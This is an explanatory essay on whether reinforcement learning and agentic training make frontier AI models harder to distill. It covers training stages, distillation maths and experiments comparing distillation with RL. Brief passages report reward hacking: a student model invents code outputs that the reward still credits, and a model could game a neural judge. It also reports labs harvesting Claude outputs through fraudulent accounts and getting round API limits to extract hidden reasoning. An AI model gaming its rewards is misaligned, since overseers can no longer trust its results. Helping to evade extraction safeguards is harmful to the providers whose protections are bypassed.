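# Whether reinforcement learning and agentic training make frontier AI capabilities harder to distill

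## How one model learns from another, and what reinforcement learning adds

Distillation is the practice of training one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, usually stronger model, the teacher. Developers often distill their own models to get a small, cheap model that behaves much like a large, expensive one. A developer can also distill a rival's model by paying for access, collecting its outputs and training on them. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an article in the AI research newsletter Interconnects, responds to one such case. Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, had accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's outputs and training on them.

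Distillation is an attractive shortcut for followers, meaning developers whose models trail the best ones. People disagree about whether it still works as well as it did, because the strongest models now owe more of their ability to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and a program scores the attempts. The dispute is about both how much ability a student model gains from another model's outputs and whether followers are falling further behind. These questions could have different answers, since a follower might learn less from outputs and still keep pace by other means. It helps to know how developers make a model, and at which points they can use another model's text, when answering either question.

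### The stages of training

A language model takes in text and outputs a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. To write, it picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are billions of numbers that training adjusts.

The leading companies publish little about how they train their models, but the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, publishes nearly everything. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes each stage of training a 32-billion-parameter model, and the data, code and intermediate versions are public. Olmo 3 is well short of the frontier, but its training stages follow the usual order.

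In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict each next token in 5.5 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers and computer code. Mid-training continues this on 100 billion more carefully selected tokens, with a heavy share of maths problems, code and instructions. The Olmo team included worked reasoning in this set to prepare the model for later training. The model then trains on another 100 billion tokens, many of them from long documents, to learn to handle long inputs.

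The resulting model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) addresses this by training it on example answers written by people or other models. Olmo 3's SFT set held about 20 billion tokens, according to Interconnects. Preference tuning then trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers. The last stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the model attempts tasks and a checker scores the attempts.

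Only the later stages change what training optimises. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), a study that retrained a small model from the previous Olmo generation, lists the same prediction objective for mid-training and SFT, except that SFT applies it only to the assistant's side of the conversation. RLVR replaces the prediction objective with the score.

The first version of the 32B reasoning model took about 56 days to train on a cluster of 1,024 H100 chips. About 47 of those days went to the stages up to long-input training, and only about five to the final reinforcement learning runs. The team then continued its best reinforcement learning run for another 21 days on 224 chips and released the improved model as Olmo 3.1. By Ettinger and colleagues' figures, those 21 extra days alone used about 12% as many chip-days as pretraining.

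### Two meanings of distillation

The term "distillation" comes from *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015), where it had a narrower meaning. The paper's models sorted inputs into classes, such as pictures into kinds of object. The labels used in ordinary training give only the correct class, but a trained model also assigns a probability to every wrong class, and those probabilities contain information about how the classes are related. For example, a model may give a picture of a BMW a tiny probability of being a garbage truck, but that probability is still many times higher than the one it gives to a carrot. A student model trained to match all of the teacher's probabilities therefore learns something about which classes the teacher treats as similar.

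The wrong answers often have probabilities so close to zero that they barely affect training, so Hinton and colleagues flattened the list first. A network computes a raw score $z_i$ for each class and turns the scores into probabilities by

$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

where $T$, the temperature, is normally 1. Raising it shrinks the differences between classes. In a test on handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one, trained in the ordinary way, made 146. When the smaller network also had to match the large one's probabilities at a temperature of 20, it made 74. In another run the student never saw a single 3 during distillation, and after one correction to its bias for that class it still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the probabilities that the teacher gave to "3" on pictures of other digits.

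A language model is the same kind of classifier. Its classes are the perhaps 100,000 tokens in its vocabulary, and it assigns each one a probability at every position in the text. Distillation in the 2015 sense therefore requires the teacher's probabilities for all of these tokens at every position.

Most people now use "distillation" to mean something simpler. A developer sends prompts to a stronger model, usually through an API (an interface that lets software send requests to the model), saves the replies and trains its own model on them. Interconnects prefers to call this synthetic data. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) distinguishes the two kinds of distillation by what the student has to match: soft labels, which require access to the teacher's inner workings, or hard labels, which are the tokens the teacher wrote.

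Closed models allow only the second. OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-5.4*, says token probabilities are available only when the model's reasoning is switched off. Even then, customers get probabilities for a few leading candidates, not the whole vocabulary; one user in the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* reported getting 20 per token from GPT-5.4. OpenAI's reference page for a newer model, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists effort settings from low to max, with no way to turn reasoning off, so if the GPT-5.4 rule still holds, that model returns no probabilities at all. Anthropic's guide to using Claude through OpenAI's software lists the request for probabilities as "ignored". On Google's forum, the developer who opened *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* could get them from Gemini 2.5 Flash but not from 3.1 Pro or 3.6 Flash.

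That leaves the text, and training on text is SFT. For a prompt $x$ and a teacher's answer made up of the tokens $y_1$ to $y_n$, the quantity that training pushes down is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the student, with weights $\theta$, assigns to the teacher's next token, given the prompt and the teacher's earlier tokens. If the student gives that token a probability of 0.9, the token adds about 0.1 to the loss. If the student gives it 0.01, the token adds 4.6 and causes a much larger update to the weights. The 2015 method differs only in that, at each position, it replaces the loss on the teacher's token with an average over the whole vocabulary, weighted by the teacher's probabilities.

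SFT trains a model to imitate every token of the answer. The blogger nrehiew points out in *SFT, RL, and On-Policy Distillation Through a Distributional Lens* that the loss treats a mathematical operator, which the answer may depend on, the same as a "therefore", which is only a stylistic choice.

### One step of reinforcement learning

RLVR can train a model without example answers, as long as there is a way to check the model's own. For example, the problem might be "What is the sum of the positive divisors of 360?", whose answer is 1,170. The model writes, say, 16 rollouts, which are complete attempts with all their working. They differ because the model picks its tokens partly at random. A short program finds the final number in each and compares it with 1,170. If four attempts are right, each of those gets a reward of 1 and the other twelve get 0.

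The developer then turns the rewards into a training signal. Raschka's *The State of Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* explains Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the method DeepSeek used for its R1 model. GRPO scores each attempt relative to the others in its group. In this example, four of the sixteen attempts succeeded, so the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. GRPO subtracts the average from each reward and divides the result by the standard deviation, which gives each correct attempt a score of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update raises the probability of the tokens in the correct attempts and lowers the probability of those in the wrong ones, in proportion to the size of these scores. Practical versions add safeguards, such as a limit on how far one update can move any token's probability. The developer then discards the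 attempts, and the slightly changed model moves on to the next batch of problems.

The model has found working methods for summing divisors by trial and error, without being shown any, and training has made those methods more likely. Reinforcement learning gives it little feedback, because a rollout of several thousand tokens gets one score, whereas SFT supplies a target at each token. If all 16 attempts fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. This is a reason to run SFT first, as a cold start that makes the model good enough to succeed occasionally. A cold start is not strictly necessary, since DeepSeek trained a variant, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning straight from a pretrained model.

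The checker has to be hard to exploit. DeepSeek used simple rules to reward reasoning, one for a correct final answer and one for putting the working between the right markers. Raschka reports that the company avoided using a neural network as the judge because a model under heavy training may find ways to get high scores from it without solving the problem.

### Whose text the model trains on

The model being trained generated the 16 rollouts, so RLVR is on-policy ("policy" is the field's word for that model). SFT on a teacher's answers is off-policy because a different model generated the text. In on-policy distillation, a hybrid of the two, the student generates the text and the teacher scores each token, but the standard form requires the teacher's token probabilities.

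The distinction also affects the model's other behaviour. In an experiment by nrehiew, one copy of a model was trained by SFT and another by reinforcement learning to fix a bug in a short function without changing anything else. On kinds of bug that neither had met in training, the two copies fixed similar shares, 77.5% for SFT and 79.2% for reinforcement learning. However, the SFT copy rewrote far more code than necessary (0.450 against 0.063 on a measure of edit distance) and scored lower on a general coding test, 28.6% against 32.0%. nrehiew argues that a model's own attempts stay close to what it already does, so training on them moves it to the nearest behaviour that works. A teacher's text can be much further from the model's existing behaviour, so training on it may damage unrelated abilities. This is one blogger's result on one narrow skill, but the mechanism is plausible and other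 researchers have also argued for it.

### The same loop for a coding agent

An agent is a model that acts through tools over many steps. To train one to fix software, a developer builds an environment with a copy of a project's files on an isolated machine, tools such as a command line and a file editor, and a checker. The model reads a description of the bug, opens a file, runs the project's tests, reads the error message, edits a line and runs the tests again. It continues until it marks the job as finished or reaches a limit. The sequence of actions and results is called an agent trajectory.

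The model works in sixteen copies of the environment, producing sixteen trajectories. The checker runs a set of tests on the files each trajectory leaves behind, and the trajectory earns a reward of 1 if they all pass. This single reward covers dozens of decisions. The update is then calculated as in the divisors of 360 example, except that it applies only to tokens the model wrote, not to the file contents and error messages returned by the tools.

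Much of what a model learns from reinforcement learning depends on how the developer writes the checker. nrehiew's bug-fixing task had two checks, one for whether the function worked and one for how much of it had changed. With only the first check, a model that replaced the whole function with a new working one would have earned full marks.

### What a paying outsider gets

A customer of a closed model receives some of what this process produces. Anthropic's *Thinking*, OpenAI's *Reasoning models* and Google's *Gemini thinking* describe much the same arrangement in their developer documentation.

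| Part of the work | What the customer can read |
|---|---|
| Final answer | All of it |
| Tool calls | The calls and, where the customer's software runs the tool, the results |
| Notes between tool calls | Short progress messages, on some models |
| Reasoning trace | Nothing; an encrypted copy at most |
| Reasoning summary | A short account, usually only on request |
| Length of the reasoning | A token count or a charge on the bill |
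| Token probabilities | None from most reasoning models |
| Environments, reward functions, failed training rollouts | Nothing |

When an agent works on a customer's files, the model sends a request to run a command, the customer's own software runs it, and the result goes back to the model for the next step. The customer therefore has a record of the agent's tool calls, but can't read the reasoning between them, despite paying for all of it. According to OpenAI, that reasoning can run from a few hundred tokens to tens of thousands.

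The customer's software sends the encrypted copy back unchanged on the next turn, and the provider's servers decrypt it so the model can continue its earlier reasoning. At Anthropic, a different model writes the summaries, and the company says it returns them instead of the full text partly to prevent misuse. Its newest models may also refuse a request to write out their reasoning in the answer, under a refusal category named "reasoning_extraction". Google once showed Gemini's full reasoning traces but later withdrew them, and Interconnects thinks this was probably for fear of distillation. By contrast, anyone who runs a model with downloadable weights can read both its reasoning and its token probabilities.

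The items in the table's last row never pass through the API in any form. A customer can give the finished model the same problem 16 times and will get some wrong answers, but these are not the failures that shaped the model in training, and without a checker the customer cannot tell which answers are wrong.

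## The argument that distillation is getting harder, and how much ability now comes from reinforcement learning

Some researchers think these limits on what a customer can see make distillation harder than it used to be. Their argument has four premises:

1. A growing share of the improvement in the best models comes from reinforcement learning.
2. The outputs a customer can see reveal little of what reinforcement learning taught the model, because the provider hides the reasoning.
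3. Imitating long agent trajectories transfers skill poorly.
4. Followers cannot cheaply run the missing reinforcement learning themselves.

Hidden reasoning and long trajectories make distillation harder in different kinds of task. On a maths problem the visible output may be a single number, so hiding the reasoning hides nearly everything. A coding agent leaves a long visible record of commands and edits, so the argument needs a separate reason why copying that record would fail. If premises 1 to 3 are true, a follower gains less from a rival's outputs, but it falls further behind only if premise 4 is also true.

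Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects and worked on Olmo 3, argued in the February 2026 article about Anthropic's accusations that distilling from a stronger model is harder when the best models need reinforcement learning at scale. Most of the compute in reinforcement learning goes to generating attempts, and "it can't be generations from another model". A company trying to catch up can buy example answers from a rival, but its own model has to produce the attempts.

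Lambert made a similar point a year earlier in Interconnects' *RL backlog*, when OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of training R1 on the hidden reasoning of its o1 model. He thought this extremely unlikely, partly because copying that reasoning would probably have been harder than following the reinforcement learning recipe DeepSeek published.

DeepSeek's methods give some technical support for Lambert's sentence. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the company generates a large batch of attempts and makes several updates from it, so by the last update the attempts come from a slightly older version of the model. Failed attempts that the current model is no longer likely to write can destabilise training, so DeepSeek discards them once they pass a threshold. If a slightly older version of the same model can cause this problem, another company's model should cause a bigger one. However, DeepSeek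 keeps successful attempts even when the current model is unlikely to write them, which fits the common practice of learning from a teacher's good answers through SFT.

### Four meanings of "harder"

Suppose a teacher model can fix 80% of the bugs in a test set and a follower's model can fix 40%. "Harder" could mean that the follower needs more queries. Training on 100,000 of the teacher's transcripts might once have raised the follower's model to 60%, and now it takes a million. That costs more money and requires more accounts, but followers may be able to manage both. Interconnects estimated from Anthropic's figures that Moonshot and MiniMax collected 150 to 400 billion tokens from Claude, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. That is roughly 7 to 20 times the size of Olmo 3's SFT set.

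It could also mean that the student levels off at 60% however many transcripts the follower buys. In that case the follower needs a larger student or another kind of training.

A third possibility is that the student can still reach 80%, but only after the follower spends more of its own compute. Lambert's February statement is about this extra compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) similarly argues that distillation may let a follower match a given level of ability with several times less compute, but that the follower will probably still have to build environments and do the reinforcement learning itself. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, cites Lambert for this last point, so it isn't independent confirmation.

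Finally, "harder" could mean a longer lag, with the follower reaching 80% a year after the teacher instead of six months. Outsiders can measure this without knowing how anyone trained their models. But the lag also depends on chips, staff and release dates, so it is weak evidence about distillation.

### How distillation can matter less while followers keep pace

Distillation can account for a smaller share of a follower's gains without the follower falling behind. Suppose a follower's post-training once added 10 points to the score of its pretrained model, 8 from SFT on a rival's outputs and 2 from its own reinforcement learning. Two years later, post-training adds 40 points, 10 from the rival's outputs and 30 from reinforcement learning. Distillation's share has dropped from 80% to 25%, even though it adds more points than before.

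Whether this follower loses ground depends on how much it costs to reproduce the 30 points from reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning is cheap to repeat once the method is known, premise 4 is false, and the follower can keep up while relying less on its rival. If it is expensive, the follower gains little beyond the 10 points from distillation, and the gap grows.

The gap can also grow even if distillation works as well as ever. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent over ten times more on compute in 2025 than the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Epoch tentatively guesses that distillation makes a tenfold compute gap several times smaller but doesn't close it. A leader that kept adding chips could therefore increase its lead over a follower that was distilling successfully.

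### How much compute goes to reinforcement learning

Premise 1 is about ability, but developers more often publish figures for compute. DeepSeek's figures allow a rough before-and-after comparison. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), post-training took about 5,000 of the 2.788 million GPU-hours in V3's full training, or 0.2%. This understates how much V3 owed to reinforcement learning, because part of its post-training was distillation from DeepSeek's R1 models, and the 5,000 hours exclude the reinforcement learning that produced those models.

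A year later, *DeepSeek-V3.2* reported a reinforcement learning budget of more than 10% of the cost of pretraining. If that refers to V3's pretraining run of 2.664 million GPU-hours, the budget was at least 266,000 GPU-hours, over fifty times what V3's post-training used.

The extra reinforcement learning for Olmo 3.1 came to a similar 12%, but that figure covers only one successful run. Ettinger and colleagues say they ran each post-training stage several times to find good settings, because the theory of post-training, especially of reinforcement learning, is less developed.

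The highest figure is for Composer 2.5, a coding model that the software company Cursor released in May 2026. Cursor built it from Kimi K2.5, a Moonshot model with downloadable weights. According to *Model Drop*, from the newsletter handyai (2026), 85% of the total compute went to Cursor's own post-training and reinforcement learning. By that figure, Cursor used nearly six times as much compute as Moonshot had used on the base model.

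Reinforcement learning's share may be lower than 85%, because that figure may include continued pretraining. *A technical report on Composer 2* says Cursor trained the previous version first with continued pretraining on a mix heavy in code, then with large-scale reinforcement learning. If Composer 2.5 followed the same order, some of the 85% was ordinary next-token prediction. A company that borrows its base model and cares mainly about coding will also use an unusually high share of its compute on post-training. Cursor has since announced that it is training a much larger model from scratch, with ten times the total compute, so it evidently doesn't think post-training on a borrowed base is enough.

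The large Chinese releases of 2026 involve a lot of reinforcement learning, but the descriptions of it are hard to turn into percentages. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, codepointer's summary of the technical report, says that Moonshot trained nine complete models by reinforcement learning, one for each combination of three domains (general, agentic and coding) and three levels of reasoning effort, and then distilled all nine into the model it released. According to the same summary, Moonshot created 51 million sandboxes, the isolated virtual machines in which an agent runs its commands, during training and evaluation. An agent may use a sandbox for two commands or two thousand, so the count is little help in estimating reinforcement learning's share of compute.

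DeepSeek adopted a similar design for *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). It trained separate specialists in areas such as maths, coding and agent tasks, each with SFT followed by reinforcement learning, and combined them through on-policy distillation. Both companies now do several reinforcement learning runs for each model they release, so a return to the 0.2% of 2024 is unlikely.

There is also some theoretical reason to expect reinforcement learning's share of training compute to rise. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) fits a formula that predicts a model's results from its size, its pretraining and its reinforcement learning compute. The paper then simulates 260 compute budgets for each model size to find the best way to divide each one. The best share for reinforcement learning rose with the total budget. This trend supports premise 1, but the simulated budgets stop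 at $10^{21}$ operations, and Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1 took about $4 \times 10^{24}$, or 4,000 times more. The trend may not continue that far.

None of these figures come from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, and the premise is mostly about their models. Industry analysts say these companies have shifted in the same direction. Kourabi and Patel (2026), of the research firm SemiAnalysis, wrote in January that "major capability gains are coming from ramping RL compute". They had been predicting this since June 2025, so they had a position to defend, but they also follow the companies closely.

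### How much of the improvement it explains

DeepSeek credits V3.2's reasoning scores to the extra compute it used for reinforcement learning, and reports in *DeepSeek-V3.2* that performance kept improving as it used more. It also says open models are weak on hard tasks because they get too little post-training compute. These are a developer's explanations of its own results, but one of its experiments isolates the effect better.

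The team took a version of V3.2 that had only been through SFT and gave it reinforcement learning on synthetic agent tasks alone. One task was to plan a three-day trip with no repeated hotels or restaurants and with spending limits that depended on the hotel's price. Scores rose substantially on three tool-use benchmarks whose environments and tools were not part of the training. Another version, whose reinforcement learning covered only search and code, did not improve on these benchmarks. So reinforcement learning added something that SFT had not, and how much depended heavily on which environments the developer had built.

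A second result is harder to interpret. DeepSeek trained a variant called Speciale only on reasoning data, with a weaker penalty for long answers than the standard model's. Speciale scored 30.6% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, while the standard model scored 25.1%. But it also wrote about 35,000 tokens per question, up from 21,000, so some of the gain probably came from reasoning at greater length.

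Some evidence points the other way, including some from DeepSeek itself. The company says V3.2 knows less about the world than the leading closed models because it had less total training compute, and it planned to fix this with more pretraining. Moonshot makes the point more strongly. According to genaiassembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, Moonshot's report opens by criticising open developers for improving post-training quickly while leaving their base models at around a trillion parameters. Moonshot predicted that the gap to the best closed models would keep widening if this continued.

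Moonshot therefore scaled up both. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and *Kimi K3* (2026) reports about 2.5 times better scaling efficiency than its predecessor K2, from changes in architecture, data and training recipe. According to codepointer's summary, this means K3 reaches the same prediction loss with 2.5 times less training compute, so the gain is in pretraining. At its release in July, K3 trailed only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in Moonshot's own tests. Moonshot, one of the closest followers, achieved this with a much bigger base model as well as a lot of reinforcement learning.

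Taken together, this is good evidence that reinforcement learning accounts for more of the improvement than it did in 2024, though it doesn't establish that reinforcement learning accounts for most of it.

### Lambert's judgement in August 2026

Lambert returned to the subject in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives to open models*, a response to a claim that distillation was becoming more important. He concluded that it "is becoming less impactful". He argued that before developers scaled up reinforcement learning, SFT supplied far more of the improvement over the base model, so good SFT data from a rival was more useful. Now SFT starts a long process in which the developer generates and filters more data, then does extensive reinforcement learning.

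He still sees a use for distillation when a follower enters a new domain. His example is CritPt, a benchmark of research-level physics on which American companies are far ahead. A follower could use a frontier model's answers there for a first round of SFT. codepointer notes that K3 trails the leading American models by a wide margin on CritPt, which suggests that there is plenty left to gain.

Another of his reasons, which has little to do with reinforcement learning, is that the strongest model is often not the best teacher. Two open projects, OpenThoughts and Olmo, have found it very hard to update their recipes to use the strongest models, and a smaller model often works better. If this is true in general, a follower may gain little from access to the best closed model, even for skills that SFT teaches well.

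Lambert gives no measurements of how much each stage contributes. He bases his judgement on his experience building post-training recipes and on what other developers have published, so it is informed but hard to check. He also says that followers get their SFT data by circumventing the API's restrictions and extracting the reasoning, and that answers without the reasoning would be very hard to train on. This supports premise 2 only as long as providers keep the reasoning hidden.

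### Why a share of compute is not a share of ability

Even the compute figures are less comparable than they look, because a developer could accurately report reinforcement learning's share as either operations or chip time. The two measures differ because reinforcement learning spends much of its time generating text, which uses chips inefficiently. In its cost estimates, Epoch AI assumes that reinforcement learning achieves 5 to 20% of a chip's peak speed, against 15 to 35% for pretraining and SFT. At the midpoints of those ranges, a reinforcement learning run with 10% as many operations as pretraining would take 20% as much chip time.

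Reinforcement learning's share of compute can also move in the opposite direction from the ability it adds. Epoch AI thinks reinforcement learning has probably become much more compute-efficient since OpenAI's o1 and o3 models, but warns that "the RL scaling data is thin". If a developer gets the same improvement from half the compute, reinforcement learning's share of the compute budget falls while its contribution to the model stays the same. The published figures also mostly leave out experiments, which Epoch AI says account for most compute spending at AI companies.

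Dividing up the ability itself is harder because the stages depend on each other. Rush reports that Cursor found lowering the pretraining loss improved the results of later reinforcement learning. Suppose an old base model scores 20 on some test and reaches 45 after reinforcement learning, while a new base model scores 30 and reaches 70. The total gain, from the old base model to the new model after reinforcement learning, is 50 points. Reinforcement learning accounts for 25 of those points, or half, if its contribution is measured on the old base, and 40, or 80%, if it is measured on the new one. Both calculations are correct, and no experiment could show which is the right way to divide the gain.

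An ability that took a lot of reinforcement learning to produce may still be easy to copy. When DeepSeek built V3.2, it first trained specialist models by large-scale reinforcement learning, then used them to generate training data for the final model. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that models trained on this data performed only marginally worse than the specialists, and that further reinforcement learning effectively removed the difference. But DeepSeek had advantages that a company trying to copy a rival's model as its customer lacks, since the models it trained started from the same base model as the specialists and it could give them the specialists' full reasoning.

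## Whether skills gained by reinforcement learning pass to a student that sees the full reasoning

A follower copying a rival's closed model usually has a different base model and can't see the full reasoning, whereas DeepSeek faced neither obstacle with its V3.2 specialists. Some strong models show their full reasoning traces, so researchers can study the two obstacles separately. The more that students with other base models learn from full traces, the more protection a lab gets from hiding them.

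### DeepSeek-R1 and its students

In the best-known test, from January 2025, DeepSeek used R1 to generate 800,000 samples and trained six smaller models on them, four from Alibaba's Qwen family and two from Meta's Llama family (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). The students received only supervised fine-tuning, although DeepSeek expected reinforcement learning would have improved them substantially.

The table gives the share of problems that R1 and the Qwen students solved in a single attempt. AIME 2024 and MATH-500 contain competition maths problems, GPQA Diamond has graduate-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench has programming problems. The last row shows results for the same 32B Qwen base model after reinforcement learning instead of distillation.

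| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Distilled Qwen 32B | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Distilled Qwen 14B | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Distilled Qwen 7B | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen 32B, reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |

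The 32B student came within about 7 points of R1 on AIME. Smaller students did worse, especially on the harder tests. The 1.5B student scored 10 points below the 32B student on MATH-500 and 44 points below it on AIME. The skills also transferred unevenly. The 1.5B student scored higher than OpenAI's GPT-4o on AIME, 28.9% to 9.3%, but lower on GPQA Diamond, 33.8% to 49.9%.

Epoch AI finds the same unevenness when it converts these results into pretraining compute savings, with distillation saving several times the compute on GPQA Diamond and multiple orders of magnitude on MATH. Epoch therefore distrusts estimates based on one benchmark, and would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad set of abilities. It adds that distilling R1 can take as few as 4 billion tokens, at most 3% of what Interconnects estimated Moonshot and MiniMax had collected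 from Claude.

DeepSeek trained the 32B model in the last row for more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on maths, code and science problems. It still scored 25.6 points lower on AIME than its distilled counterpart. DeepSeek concluded that distillation was the cheaper and better way to improve a small model, but that going beyond the existing frontier might need stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

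So a student with a different base model can learn a lot from full traces, but it isn't clear how much of what the student learns came from R1's reinforcement learning. R1 has 671 billion parameters, far more than any of its students, so its traces also contain things it learned in pretraining.

### When reinforcement learning is the only difference

Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, compared a 1.5B Qwen maths model with a version of the same model trained with RLVR. The base model solved 62.6% of MATH-500 and the RLVR version solved 74.8%. They then used SFT to train the base model on the RLVR version's correct answers to the 7,500 training questions, with up to eight answers per question. This raised the base model's score to 74.2%, a gain of 11.6 points, compared with 12.2 from RLVR.

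To test whether any set of correct answers would have had the same effect, Kim and colleagues trained the base model on its own correct answers. It reached only 63.4%, so the RLVR version's answers were better training material even though both sets were correct. The reason is unclear, since the RLVR version's answers weren't noticeably longer and contained fewer phrases such as "wait" or "let's verify".

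This is the most direct evidence that a student can learn from text a skill its teacher gained by reinforcement learning. But it tests the easiest possible case, because the student starts as the same model the teacher was before RLVR, and it covers only small models and maths. Even so, it counts against the idea that such skills are inherently hard to imitate.

### Later comparisons of the two methods

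DeepSeek's ranking of distillation above reinforcement learning does not always hold. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) trained eight base models of 0.5B to 8B parameters with each method separately, using the same maths questions. The teacher was usually a 14B Qwen model that had itself been trained with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning gave seven of the eight students a higher average score across three maths benchmarks than distillation did.

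For the five smallest students, the researchers could also afford to run reinforcement learning after distillation.

| Student | Untrained | Distillation | Reinforcement learning | Distillation, then reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 24.3 | 35.8 | 40.3 | 41.6 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 34.5 | 61.1 | 64.6 | 65.1 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 64.5 | 71.6 | 72.6 | 73.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2.2 | 19.8 | 24.3 | 30.5 |
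| Gemma 2B | 10.6 | 13.5 | 14.7 | 21.5 |

The combination scored highest every time. It beat reinforcement learning alone by about a point or less for the Qwen students, but by more than 6 points for the Llama and Gemma students, whose base models were much weaker at these problems and came from a different family than the teacher.

The one student that did better with distillation, a 7B Qwen maths model, tended to answer questions by writing Python code and then making up the code's output. This often gave the right answer, so reinforcement learning rewarded it. The teacher's traces contained no such code, and distillation removed the behaviour.

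The results from DeepSeek and from Javaheri and colleagues are compatible because the teachers were so different. DeepSeek trained its students on 800,000 samples from a much larger model, while Javaheri and colleagues used one answer per question from a model that, in most cases, was only a few times the student's size. A teacher only slightly more capable than its student can add little beyond what the student could learn by trial and error. A follower copying a frontier model is probably closer to DeepSeek's situation.

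Javaheri and colleagues also argue that reinforcement learning outperforms distillation at 32B. They compared DeepSeek's distilled 32B model with DAPO, which other researchers had trained from the same base model by reinforcement learning. DAPO scored 93.6% and the distilled model scored 91.4%. I don't put much weight on this comparison.

because the test cut answers off at 2,048 tokens, and models distilled from R1 tend to reason at length. DeepSeek's own paper gives the same distilled model 94.3% on MATH-500, where Javaheri and colleagues measured 90.2%. That difference is larger than DAPO's lead.

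The finding that the combination works best has more support. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes several attempts to improve on SFT followed by reinforcement learning. Some of the reported gains came from bugs in the training software, and once researchers fixed these, the simple sequence did best.

### Single attempts and the ceiling

A single-attempt score hides an important difference between the two methods. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in $k$ attempts is

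$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

Averaged over a set of problems, pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@k at large $k$ indicates the share of problems the model can solve at all. The two can move in opposite directions. Kim and colleagues give the example of a model that solves two problems 90% of the time and a third 0.3% of the time. Its accuracy is about 60%, compared with 50% for a model that solves each of the three half the time. But over 256 attempts, the first model averages about 85% and the second almost 100%.

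Javaheri and colleagues found that reinforcement learning raised their students' accuracy more than distillation did, while distillation raised pass@k more at large $k$. *Defenses Against Stealing Reasoning Must Consider the Reasoning Boundary*, their paper for a workshop at the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, concludes that distillation is the more efficient way to raise a student's ceiling. The paper treats that ceiling as an indication of how far later reinforcement learning could improve the student.

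Distillation doesn't always increase the share of problems a model can solve given many attempts, though. Kim and colleagues compared two distilled versions of the 1.5B Qwen maths model on AIME 2025. DeepSeek's version, trained on the 800,000 samples, solved 70.0% of the problems within 256 attempts, against 56.7% for the base model. Kim's team trained the other version, using a different teacher and only questions that the base model could already solve within 256 attempts. That version became more accurate, but it did not solve more of the problems when given that many attempts.

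Kim and colleagues conclude that distillation raises the ceiling on what a student can solve only when it brings new knowledge, and that learning better reasoning patterns isn't enough. Their experiment doesn't quite prove this, because the two versions also differed in teacher and in the amount of data (their training set had at most 30,000 answers). Still, a follower would do well to ask a rival's model questions that its own model never gets right.

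### Mode-covering and mode-seeking

Javaheri and colleagues explain the difference with two measures of how far apart two probability distributions are. Let $\pi_T(y)$ be the probability that the teacher writes answer $y$, and $\pi_\theta(y)$ the probability that the student does. The forward KL divergence averages over the teacher's answers:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_T \,\|\, \pi_\theta) = \sum_y \pi_T(y) \log \frac{\pi_T(y)}{\pi_\theta(y)}$$

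The reverse KL divergence averages over the student's:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_T) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y) \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_T(y)}$$

The forward and reverse divergences are both zero if the student matches the teacher exactly, so the choice between them matters only when the student can't match it. The forward divergence is large when the student almost never gives an answer that the teacher often gives, while the reverse divergence is large when the student often gives an answer that the teacher almost never gives.

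Suppose a teacher solves a problem by algebra 49% of the time and by geometry 49% of the time, and gives a muddled wrong answer the other 2%. A specialist student uses algebra 96% of the time and geometry 2%, and gives a muddled answer 2% of the time. A generalist student uses each method 30% of the time and gives a muddled answer 40% of the time. The generalist has the lower forward divergence (0.42, against 1.24 for the specialist), so that measure favours the generalist even though it is right only 60% of the time. Reverse divergence favours the specialist (0.58, against 0.90 for the generalist), which is right 98% of the time.

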